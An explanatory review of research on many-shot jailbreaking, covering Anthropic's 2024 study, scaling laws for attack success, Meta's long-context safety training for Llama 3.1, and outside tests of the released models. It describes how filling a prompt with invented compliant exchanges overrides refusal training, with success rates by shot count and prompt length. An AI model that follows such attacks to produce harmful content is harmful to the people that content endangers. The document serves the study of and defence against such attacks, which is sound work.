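# Llama 3's long-context safety training and many-shot jailbreaking

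## What Anthropic found about many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models. An attacker fills a prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real harmful request at the end. With enough of these exchanges, a model that would normally refuse tends to continue the pattern and answer. Anthropic described the attack in April 2024 and found that training a model to resist it only raised the number of exchanges the attack needed. Three months later, Meta reported that fine-tuning had "effectively" neutralized the attack in Llama 3.

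### How the attack works

The attack needs a long prompt. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's post accompanying the research, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and some held a million or more by April 2024. Developers lengthened the window so that people could work with whole books or large bodies of code, but this also made room for hundreds of invented conversations.

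Those conversations are effective because of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations. The model translates the next English word into French without being told to. Researchers call each example a shot. In many-shot jailbreaking, a shot is one invented question-and-answer exchange.

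Safety training, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. A base model, trained on a huge body of text, continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. SFT is further training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In both, as Ackerman and Panickssery explain, special markers separate the user's text from the assistant's, and the text under the assistant's marker usually shows the assistant behaving well. Many-shot jailbreaking puts many examples of harmful compliance under that marker, which pushes the model towards answering despite its training to refuse.

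When the prompt contains only a few invented exchanges, the model usually refuses the harmful request. Other researchers had already studied these short versions of the attack, so the new element in 2024 was the much larger number of exchanges. The basic form of the attack requires API access, because consumer chat sites do not let users insert invented turns into the conversation history.

### Results on the models of 2023

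Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of the tests in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* on Claude 2.0. They tried to draw out three kinds of behaviour: answers to harmful requests in four categories, answers typical of a malign personality (on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy), and insults in reply to harmless questions. For the harmful requests, they prompted Claude 2.0 to sort responses into refusals and potentially harmful answers. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

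The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered, as Anil and colleagues measured it.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

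Anil and colleagues sum up their Claude 2.0 results by saying that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, but the detailed figures vary by type of request. The rate of insulting replies passed 50% at around 8 shots, while violent requests still failed more often than not at 205. "Consistently" describes the results for insults (above 90% at 256 shots) and personality questions (close to 100% beyond 128) better than it describes those for the most dangerous requests.

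The team also used the personality questions to attack OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral. About 128 shots were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour. This behaviour was easier to elicit than a detailed answer to a dangerous request, because the model only had to pick yes or no. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many shots the researchers could fit.

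A separate group within the team used its own code to repeat the attack on Claude 2.0 with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier method in the benchmark had succeeded on 2% against the same model.

Anil and colleagues tested what happens when the demonstrations and the final request differ in topic, because an attacker who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in the prompt. For requests about deception, demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception. In most of the other categories, a mismatch weakened the attack somewhat, but more shots still helped. A defender therefore cannot rely on the attacker's ignorance of the subject, at least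 when the demonstrations are diverse.

### The power law

Success rates are a blunt measure while an attack is mostly failing. A model that answers nothing at 4 shots and nothing at 16 may still have moved closer to answering. To detect such movement, Anil and colleagues also recorded the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses, a measure of how improbable a model finds a given response. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that response, so a lower value for a harmful response means a stronger attack. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

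NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C is the starting resistance, since the NLL at one shot equals C + K. The exponent α determines how quickly added shots reduce that resistance. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), so with α = 0.5 the term shrinks by about 29%. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows.

When K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes: log NLL = log C − α log n. C is therefore called the intercept, and α is also called the slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no demonstrations. This is slightly loose, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0. In an appendix, they give a modified law that does.

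Some invented numbers show why the distinction between intercept and exponent matters. Suppose K = 0 and a model starts to give harmful answers once the NLL falls to 2, a probability of about 14%. (The measured values for full answers ran into the hundreds, because the NLL of a long response adds up over all its tokens.) Solving C · n^(−α) = 2 gives n = (C/2)^(1/α).

| C | α | Shots the attack needs |
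| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 8 | 0 | no number is enough |

With α at 0.5, each doubling of C quadruples the number of shots the attack needs. This helps the defender, but a large enough context window cancels the gain. Halving α with C unchanged raises the number of shots needed from 16 to 256, and each shot after that lowers the NLL by less. Prompt length stops mattering only at α = 0, where the NLL stays at 8 however many demonstrations the attacker adds. A floor above the threshold, such as K = 3, would also stop the attack at any number of shots.

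Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, using Claude 2.0's base model. They take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later gave a Bayesian account of such curves that fits this view. A shared mechanism would make the attack harder to defend against, since anything that blocked it might also damage a model's ability to learn from harmless examples. The evidence is suggestive at most, because two processes can follow power laws for different reasons and the team did not test its proposed explanations of the curve.

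Anil and colleagues concluded that larger models may be more vulnerable to the attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, meaning they learned faster in context and so tended to need fewer shots before the attack worked. It is unclear how general this is, because an appendix fits results from an older family of models on two ordinary benchmarks with a law whose exponent does not depend on size.

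### What training changed

Anil and colleagues judged each defence by whether it raised the power law's intercept or lowered its exponent. They first tested general safety training, fitting the law at successive stages of ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning that included no examples of the attack. As training went on, the intercept rose, meaning that harmful responses without demonstrations became less likely, but the exponent did not fall. More of the same training would therefore not protect a model at every prompt length.

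Anthropic then used targeted SFT to train the model on the attack itself, with prompts containing up to 10 demonstrations. The demonstration questions, the demonstration answers and the final request could each be harmful or benign, and the target response was benign in all eight combinations. In tests on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again, but the exponent stayed largely the same.

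After enough of this fine-tuning, the slope for benign responses went to zero. Adding more benign demonstrations no longer made a benign response more likely, because the model had learned to give such responses by default. Harmful demonstrations still made harmful responses more likely, about as fast as before.

The targeted reinforcement learning used a smaller Claude 2.0 model, which Anil and colleagues identify in the April text as Claude Instant. The team replaced the harmlessness prompts in the usual training mixture with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. A second model scored the responses and penalized the model whenever it complied with an attack. As in the SFT experiment, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same. Raising the share of attack prompts to as much as half of the mixture made no qualitative difference. The floor K did not shift significantly in any of these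 experiments.

Anthropic wrote in its post that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs eventually appeared. The published curves stop at around 30 shots, and they show how likely a harmful response was, not how often the model gave one. The claim that the retrained models would fail at some larger number of shots is therefore an extrapolation along the fitted line. This is reasonable because the power law held up to hundreds of shots in other experiments, but it is weaker evidence than testing a retrained model with a 256-shot attack. The team also trained on no more than 10 shots, so the experiments don't show what training on much longer attacks would do.

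Anil and colleagues noted that raising the intercept might be enough in practice, because a deployed model has a finite context window and the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the intercept. (The intercept here is log C, the height of the straight line. Adding one unit to it multiplies the number of shots by e^(1/α), or about 7.4 when α is 0.5.) They doubted that this would last, because lowering the intercept also reduces the number of shots exponentially. When they combined many-shot jailbreaking with another known jailbreak, it needed fewer shots, which they interpreted as a drop in the intercept.

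In the invented example, a companion attack that cut C from 32 to 16 would reduce the shots needed from 256 to 64. A lower exponent does not guarantee protection against this. With α at 0.25, halving C from 8 to 4 cuts the number of shots from 256 to 16. A defence that only partly flattens the line can still fail suddenly if something else weakens the model's starting resistance.

The results also do not rule out that "qualitative changes to existing finetuning pipelines" would work better, although Anil and colleagues expected such changes to be hard to make without harming the model in other ways. In their view, a lasting fix has to reduce the exponent or raise the floor. Ackerman and Panickssery, the latter a co-author of the 2024 paper, later reported fine-tuning that did flatten the slope.

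### Warnings added to the prompt

Shortening the context window would also stop the attack, but Anthropic did not want to deprive users of long inputs, so it tried changing the prompt before the model processes it. The team tested two versions on Claude 2.0 against attacks of up to 205 shots. The first used in-context learning as a defence by placing 20 harmful questions with refusals before the incoming prompt. At 205 shots, this lowered the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, only from 61% to 54%. The second added a written warning before the prompt and a short reminder after it, which lowered the rate from 61% to 2%.

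Anil and colleagues describe the 61% in two ways. In the main text it is the rate for requests about deception, but in the appendix the test set is 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, since the earlier results at 205 shots show 73% for deception alone and an average of 59% over the four categories.

A larger mismatch is between Anthropic's public post and the experiment it describes. The post attributes the drop from 61% to 2% to one of several methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", but the experiment had no classification step. Every prompt got the same warning, harmful or not, and the drop came from how the model responded to it. A reader of the post could easily conclude that a classifier had detected the attacks.

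A few sentences of warning did far more to stop the attack than 20 worked examples of refusal. A model that reads a warning before every request might also refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that Anil and colleagues left to future work. The method also depends on whoever runs the model to add the warning. A company that serves its own model can do so every time, but Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and anyone who runs them can leave the warning out.

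## What Meta trained, tested and reported in July 2024

Everyone who downloads a model gets its fine-tuning, but not a warning added to the prompt. Meta used fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. It released Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024 in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B), which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. The context window grew from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes the models and calls them Llama 3.

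### How Meta measured and trained for safety

Meta tried to keep both the violation rate and the false refusal rate low. The violation rate is how often a model's responses break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often the model refuses harmless requests. Meta reported both because a model could avoid every violation by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

Meta measured the violation rate with adversarial prompts, which ranged from plain harmful requests to elaborate jailbreaks, and the false refusal rate with borderline prompts. Borderline prompts, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, sound risky but have a safe and helpful answer. Meta wrote more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability it tested. It does not state in its safety section whether people or another model judged the responses.

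The training data had the same structure. During SFT, Meta mixed safety examples with ordinary helpfulness examples. The safety examples included borderline requests with helpful answers, to teach the model to tell them from adversarial ones. Most of this data came from people working for outside vendors, and Meta added automatically generated attacks. Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

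Meta chose different safety mixtures for different model sizes after training the 8B and 70B models on a range of mixtures. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data to be about as safe as the 70B. Larger models were better at separating adversarial requests from borderline ones, so they lost less helpfulness for the same level of safety.

Meta published many-shot results only for the 405B model. Its findings on data mixtures suggest that a small model would be harder to protect, but Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable to this attack. A good result at 405B is therefore weak evidence of how well the 8B model would resist it.

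### Long examples in the training data

Meta had to include long prompts in SFT for reasons unrelated to safety. When it fine-tuned only on short examples, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in earlier training. Few people will read tens of thousands of tokens to write one training example, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate most of the long examples. These covered summarization, questions about long documents, and reasoning about large codebases.

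In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports that making long examples 0.1% of the training mixture gave the best balance between short and long tasks. A breakdown of the helpfulness data puts the share at 0.11% of examples, with an average length of about 38,000 tokens. The average example in the whole mixture had only 846 tokens, so the long examples made up about 5% of all tokens.

Those figures describe helpfulness data, not the data used to defend against many-shot jailbreaking. The long examples in the helpfulness data averaged fewer than seven turns of conversation, while a 256-shot attack has hundreds. Meta wrote only that the safety data included examples of "safe behavior in the presence of demonstrations of unsafe behavior in context". It did not say how many such examples there were, how long they were or how many demonstrations each contained. Anthropic's targeted SFT had the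 same basic design, with at most 10 demonstrations per prompt. Meta may have trained on far longer attacks, on many more examples, or on data quite similar to Anthropic's.

After SFT, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. Meta used only short prompts in DPO because it had found that this did not harm performance on long inputs as long as the SFT had gone well. It suspected this was because DPO involved fewer training steps than SFT. The DPO data included adversarial and borderline prompts, but under this recipe they would have been short. The defence against many-shot attacks therefore seems to rest on SFT alone. Meta did not report checking whether DPO on short prompts weakened that defence.

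Meta said its strategy was scalable and significantly reduced the violation rate, "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks". It reported little or no effect on false refusals and on "most helpfulness metrics", but did not name the metrics that changed. It also gave no violation rate from before the training, so readers cannot tell how far the rate fell.

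### The Many-shot and DocQA tests

Meta built two benchmarks for long prompts. One, called Many-shot, follows the design of Anil and colleagues, with a final prompt "unrelated to previous messages". A violation suggests that the earlier messages influenced the model, but only testing the same prompt without them could confirm this.

In DocQA (document question answering), the model receives a long document containing information that someone could misuse, and then answers questions about it. Unlike a many-shot jailbreak, the prompt contains no demonstrations of bad behaviour. In Meta's published example, the document sets out the principles and goals of the Irish Republican Army, and the user asks for help using such details to infiltrate and manipulate the organization. Meta wanted to know whether a model becomes less careful when the risky material is already in the prompt. A model could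 do well on DocQA and still be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, or the reverse.

Meta compared the 405B model with two competitors that it called Comp. 1 and Comp. 2. It described Llama, with or without Meta's separate safety filter, as "Pareto-better" than Comp. 2, meaning at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Llama was significantly safer than Comp. 1 but refused more harmless requests.

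Meta's claim about Comp. 2 goes further than its data. Meta wrote that Llama did better than Comp. 2 on both violation rates and false refusal rates in both tests. But according to the caption of the results chart, Meta had no borderline prompts for Many-shot and did not measure false refusals there, so the false refusal comparison covers only DocQA. The results therefore do not rule out that the training made Llama refuse too often after long chat histories, including harmless ones. Meta also wrote that the training hardly affected false refusals, but did not specify which prompts it used to check.

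Meta plotted the results as bars without printed values, so readers can only estimate the rates. The axis for violation rates stops at about 14%, so even the least safe system must have been near or below that level, and Llama's lead over it may have been only a few percentage points. Both competitors were complete products that Meta tested through an API, and they may have had their own filters. Meta also tested an open model without such filters on short prompts, but left it out of the long-prompt chart. Comparing Llama with that model would have revealed more about what the training did.

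The DocQA results have a similar gap. Meta compared Llama with other systems but did not report how Llama performed before the long-context safety training, so Llama's good result could come from that training, from the ordinary safety data or from the competitors' weaknesses.

Meta did not state how many shots the plotted results used or how varied the demonstrations were, so it is unclear how hard the Many-shot test was. Judging by Anthropic's results on mismatched topics, an unrelated final prompt could make the test easy if the demonstrations were narrow, but barely weaken the attack if they were varied. Anil and colleagues also found that changing the format of the invented dialogue shifted the intercept and, if anything, made the attack stronger. They suggested this was because the altered prompts looked less like the model's safety training. If Meta trained and tested on a single format,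 its result might not carry over to others.

Nobody outside Meta can fill these gaps by rerunning the tests, because the safety benchmarks are internal. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that outsiders cannot reproduce its numbers and gave this as its reason for not naming the competitors.

Other parts of the same paper suggest that long conversations remained a problem. Meta's red team, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, found that conversations of several turns mostly led to more harmful output. Once a model had given one harmful answer in a gradually escalating conversation, it could have difficulty recovering, and Meta expected this to happen more as context windows grew. The effect resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model itself wrote the earlier harmful answers. The red team attacked versions from throughout development, so its findings may not all apply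 to the released models.

The paper's cybersecurity benchmark also includes "many shot" prompt injection, which tries to override an application developer's instructions. It succeeded about 12% of the time against the 405B model and 38% against the 70B. The benchmark's success rates are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, so Meta probably made only 16 attempts per model with each technique. Overriding a developer's instructions is also a different goal from obtaining harmful information. Even so, these results are a reason not to read "neutralizing" as a claim about every use of many demonstrations.

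### Llama Guard 3

Meta released a separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, alongside the models. It is an 8B Llama model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Developers can use it to check the user's prompt, the main model's response or both. It covers 13 categories of harm, including violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, plus the abuse of tools that run code.

The table gives the changes that Meta measured when it added the filter to the 405B model on its English benchmark.

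| What Llama Guard 3 checked | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Responses only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes. If a model wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests without the filter, the full filter would raise that to about 4%. Checking only the responses removed almost as many violations as checking only the prompts, and added about a quarter as many false refusals. Adding the prompt check to the response check cut the remaining violations by nearly half, but raised false refusals from 1.25 times to about twice the original rate.

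The figures for Llama Guard 3 come from general English requests, so they do not measure how well the filter catches many-shot attacks. In its release-day safety post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta wrote that the filter supports longer context than before. Meta gave no separate figures for prompts with hundreds of exchanges.

For the new 128,000-token window, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) refers developers to safeguards outside the model, so that they can deal with risks in the input before the model responds. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave these safeguards out, as they can a written warning, and fine-tuning is then the only one of these defences in place.

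### Why Meta's and Anthropic's results can both be true

Meta reported that 256-shot attacks mostly failed. Anthropic had reported that its training raised the intercept of the power law but did not lower the exponent. Meta's result is compatible with either a higher intercept alone or a lower exponent.

The invented example from earlier can show this. K is again 0, and a model starts to give harmful answers once the NLL falls to 2. The untrained model has C = 8 and α = 0.5. One kind of training raises C to 64 without changing α, and another cuts α to 0.125 without changing C.

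| Training | C | α | NLL at 256 shots | Shots the attack needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Raises the intercept | 64 | 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Lowers the exponent | 8 | 0.125 | 4 | 65,536 |

The two trained models are identical at 256 shots, and a tester would find that both resist the attack. One of them fails at 1,024 shots, but only much longer prompts would reveal this. Violation rates from shorter prompts would not distinguish the models either. With one shot, the NLL is 64 in one model and 8 in the other, but both correspond to probabilities so small that a test of a few thousand prompts would probably record two violations at most. Measuring the NLL directly at two or more lengths would distinguish them.

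Raising the intercept may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledged. Their longest prompts for harmful requests had at most 256 shots and ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, or at least about 270 tokens per shot. At that length, Llama's 128,000-token window would hold no more than about 470 shots, well short of the 1,024 in the example. Meta could therefore be right that the attack no longer worked in practice, even if its training had left the exponent unchanged. A longer window or a second jailbreak could still undo this protection.

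Alternatively, Meta may have lowered the exponent, for example by training on much longer attacks than Anthropic had used. Meta's published evidence is not enough to tell this apart from a higher intercept, because it includes no curve showing how resistance changed with the number of shots.

Outsiders can measure part of such a curve because Meta released the weights of the finished models. Ackerman and Panickssery tested the 8B instruct model and found that it still became more likely to give the jailbroken response as they added shots. They could not measure how much of its resistance came from the long-context safety data, because that would require a version of the model trained without those examples. Meta released only the base and finished instruct models.

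## Outside tests of the released Llama models, October 2024 to May 2025

Three research groups tested many-shot prompts on the released Llama 3.1 models between October 2024 and May 2025. With 64 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, one group got harmful answers to 45% of its requests from the 8B instruct model, while another got none from the same model. The third group, Arora and colleagues, measured how the probability of a harmful response changed as they added demonstrations, rather than counting harmful answers. They also measured how instruction tuning had altered this relationship.

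### A Bayesian law for the attack

Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether safety training removes a harmful behaviour or only makes a model less likely to start it. Their law treats a many-shot prompt as evidence about which of two kinds of text the model is continuing: one in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, or one in which it does not. The prior odds are the odds of the compliant kind before any demonstrations, and the posterior odds are the odds after n shots:

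posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(Kn)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a harmful shot is in compliant text than in the other kind. K is how much evidence the model takes from each shot, and is unrelated to the floor K in the power law. As the odds grow, the probability of a harmful response rises towards a ceiling, its probability in compliant text.

If K is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 2, each shot doubles the odds. If safety training then cuts the prior odds by a factor of 1,000, an attacker can undo the cut with about 10 extra shots, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. Undoing a millionfold cut would take about 20 extra shots.

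The power law is more favourable to the defender. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling a model's starting NLL quadruples the number of shots an attacker needs. Under the Bayesian law, it only roughly doubles that number, because each shot adds a fixed amount of evidence.

Measurements on real models suggest that 10 shots is too low. Arora and colleagues fitted a K of only 0.035 for harmful requests to the 8B instruct model. If the ratio is still 2, undoing a thousandfold cut takes about 280 shots.

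Later shots may also count for less than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar law to the 8B instruct model's answers to yes/no personality questions and found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of shots. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of shots, for example, and one unit of evidence still doubled the odds, an attacker would need about 100 shots to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 against up to even. Starting from a million to 1 against would take about 400 shots, the same fourfold increase as under the power law.

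The personality questions also test the released model. Bigelow and colleagues asked about psychopathy and narcissism, among other traits, and picked question sets on which the model's answers shifted completely in fewer than 128 shots. Meta's training therefore did not stop the 8B model from adopting a harmful personality, although such a personality is easier to elicit than a dangerous answer.

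Arora and colleagues could not establish which law is right. They tested seven instruct models from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and built 50 many-shot prompts for each model and dataset. The average error was about 16% or 17% of the mean probability whichever law they fitted, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. In small models they trained from scratch, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. They consider their results to support the Bayesian view but not to prove it.

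### What instruction tuning changed in the 8B model

Arora and colleagues then compared the 8B base and instruct models. They concluded that instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but left the model just as able to learn that behaviour from demonstrations, so many-shot jailbreaking still worked with enough shots.

Their fitted values for harmful requests do not support the word "merely".

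| Fitted to harmful requests | 8B base | 8B instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K, the evidence taken from each shot | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Ceiling on the probability of the harmful response | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The instruct model took more than twice as much evidence from each shot (K), which helps the attacker, but its ceiling on probability was less than half as high. A lower ceiling on probability means a higher floor on NLL, which is one of the two routes to a lasting fix that Anil and colleagues named. A ceiling of 39% is still far too high to protect anyone. On the personality questions, K instead fell by more than half and the ceiling rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

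The ceilings are partly extrapolations because the prompts were fairly short. The 8B model's context was 8,000 tokens, enough for dozens of full-length answers but not hundreds. Arora and colleagues gave every harmful demonstration the same compliant opening and measured only the probability of that opening. They did not judge what the model would have written next, which could have been a refusal or something useless.

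### Attack success on the 8B model

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, collected and judged full answers. They used the plain many-shot attack as a baseline for their own method, and only the baseline is relevant here. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, and put randomly chosen demonstrations on 12 harmful topics before each one. They tried each instruction three times with different demonstrations and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

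Ma and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, to classify whether each answer was harmful. As a second score, they counted the answers that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table gives both scores as percentages of the 520 instructions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba.

| Shots | Llama, judged harmful | Llama, no refusal phrase | Qwen, judged harmful | Qwen, no refusal phrase |
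| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3.08 | 6.35 | 3.08 | 39.04 |
| 16 | 16.15 | 19.23 | 7.12 | 43.66 |
| 32 | 31.92 | 36.34 | 8.85 | 45.96 |
| 64 | 45.00 | 48.85 | 10.58 | 42.31 |
| 128 | 41.92 | 46.73 | 10.96 | 34.61 |

With no demonstrations, the 8B Llama model gave harmful answers to 3 of the 520 instructions (0.58%). With 64 demonstrations, a quarter of the 256 in Meta's claim, it gave harmful answers to 234 (45%). The long-context safety data may have helped the 8B model, but it did not neutralize this attack.

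Allowing three attempts gives higher rates than a test with one attempt would. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 45% over three attempts would mean about 18% for each. Some instructions probably succeed more easily than others, which would put the single-attempt rate higher, between 18% and 45%. Even 18% is above the top of the axis, about 14%, in Meta's plot of violation rates for the 405B model.

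The choice of score changes the Llama results by less than five percentage points at every length, but it changes the Qwen results substantially. Ma and colleagues read the Qwen responses and found that many contained no refusal but were harmless and only loosely related to the request. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified these as safe, so its score is better for comparing the two models. By that score, Llama was about four times as vulnerable as Qwen at 128 shots.

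The ranking does not hold on HarmBench, the other public set they used, where Llama Guard 3 classified 43% of the Llama model's answers as harmful at 64 shots, against 50% for Qwen. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 requests concern copyrighted text, which most models supply without any attack. This is probably why the Llama model already scored 26% with no demonstrations. If it complied with every copyright request both with no demonstrations and at 64 shots, its rate on the other requests rose from about 1% to 24%.

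On both sets, the Llama model's rate dipped between 64 and 128 shots. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that Meta's safety data may have concentrated on attacks of a particular length. If the second explanation is right, the dip is a direct result of Meta's training. On AdvBench, though, the dip is only 16 instructions out of 520, so chance could account for much of it, and the tests stopped at 128 shots.

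### Prompts that fill the context window

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested attacks of up to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1's full context window. They selected 50 clearly harmful requests that the models refused without demonstrations, and ran each test with the demonstrations in five random orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. It was right on about 96% of a sample of 500, so an attack success rate of 2% or 4% could be due to judging errors.

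Each prompt opened with either an ordinary instruction to be helpful or one of two hostile texts meant to override safety training. The table gives the percentage of requests answered after the ordinary instruction and harmful demonstrations, the condition closest to a plain many-shot attack.

| Model | 64 shots | 128 shots | 256 shots | 512 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
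| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 2 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The 70B result at 256 shots agrees with Meta's claim, but at 512 shots the model answered far more requests. Other tests by Kim and colleagues suggest that this jump happened because the prompt was approaching the limit of the context window, rather than because the power law had overcome a raised intercept. When they used longer demonstrations, so that 128 of them filled the window, the 70B model answered 88% of the requests at 128 shots. With demonstrations of ordinary length, it answered only 4% at the same number of shots.

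The content of the demonstrations mattered less than the many-shot theory predicts. At 512 shots, the 70B model answered 33% of the requests after harmless exchanges and 76% after meaningless ones. Meta had trained its models to behave safely after unsafe demonstrations, and it is not obvious why that would help when the prompt contains none. Kim and colleagues did not establish why the models fail in such cases. Arora and colleagues had also seen many models deteriorate towards the end of the context, so they discarded the last tenth of their data.

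All of these comparisons of length and content used a hostile instruction, so they measure the combined effect of the instruction and the shots. The jump at 512 shots also appeared with the ordinary instruction, so it did not depend on the hostility, but Kim and colleagues did not test the harmless and meaningless versions with that instruction.

The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' comparison of the 8B base and instruct models. The base model complied more often after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, as one would expect, while the instruct model did the reverse. The instruct model resisted harmful demonstrations better than the base model did, but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. They give no rates for the base model. The instruct model's rate peaked at 10% (5 of 50 requests) after harmful demonstrations and 22% (11 of 50) after harmless ones.

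The instruct model's better resistance to harmful demonstrations is the expected effect of Meta's long-context safety data, but ordinary refusal training, which the base model also lacks, could have had the same effect. The instruct model's greater weakness after harmless demonstrations is harder to interpret, because a base model is not trained to follow instructions and may have ignored the hostile instruction instead of resisting it. The instruct model's 22% also came at only 8 shots, and its rate was 2% or less from 128 shots on, so the length of the prompt did not cause this weakness.

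### Why the 8B results disagree

At 64 harmful demonstrations, Ma and colleagues recorded a 45% attack success rate for the 8B model, while Kim and colleagues recorded 0%. Differences in scoring are too small to explain this gap. If a single attempt succeeds 18% of the time, about 9 of Kim and colleagues' 50 requests should have succeeded in each of the five orderings, but none did. One judge is also unlikely to have been wrong so often, since the two scores for Llama agreed closely on AdvBench.

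The demonstrations themselves are a more likely cause. Ma and colleagues generated new ones with models that had no safety training, as Anil and colleagues had done. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, and they suggest that the attack may depend on harmful material the model has not seen before. If Meta's safety data resembled those public datasets, the 8B model could have learned to resist familiar attacks but few others. Neither group compared the two kinds of demonstration under the same conditions. The layout of the invented dialogue could also have contributed.

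Demonstrations can affect a model even when the attack success rate is 0%. Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses from the 8B model fell steadily with more shots, while the attack success rate stayed near zero. They therefore distrust NLL, which tends to fall in any long prompt. However, a model with a high intercept would show the same pattern before the attack starts to succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that added shots made the jailbroken response more likely is therefore compatible with a model that still refuses.

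### Whether the smaller models say anything about 405B

Meta based its claim on tests of the 405B model, but most outsiders tested smaller ones, partly because of cost. Arora and colleagues ran their other models on a single graphics processor but had to use a commercial service for the 405B, which ran a compressed version with a context of 8,192 tokens, about a sixteenth of the full window. They plotted the 405B's curve for harmful requests without printing its values. Their fits had an error of around 1% on the personality questions but 35% on harmful requests, whichever law they used, so extrapolating the curve to 256 shots would be unreliable.

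Ma and colleagues justified testing models of about 8B parameters by citing earlier evidence that an attack works about equally well on all models in a family. Kim and colleagues' results contradict this for prompts that fill the window. In the Llama family, the 8B model resisted the attack at 512 shots, but the 70B model failed. In the Qwen family, the smallest model failed and the largest mostly resisted.

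Other evidence about size is just as mixed. Meta's work on data mixtures suggests that the 405B would be easier to protect than the 8B. Among the small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch, larger ones needed more SFT before the prior shifted, which suggests the opposite. Those models had at most 114 million parameters and learned from artificial strings of symbols, so they are weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

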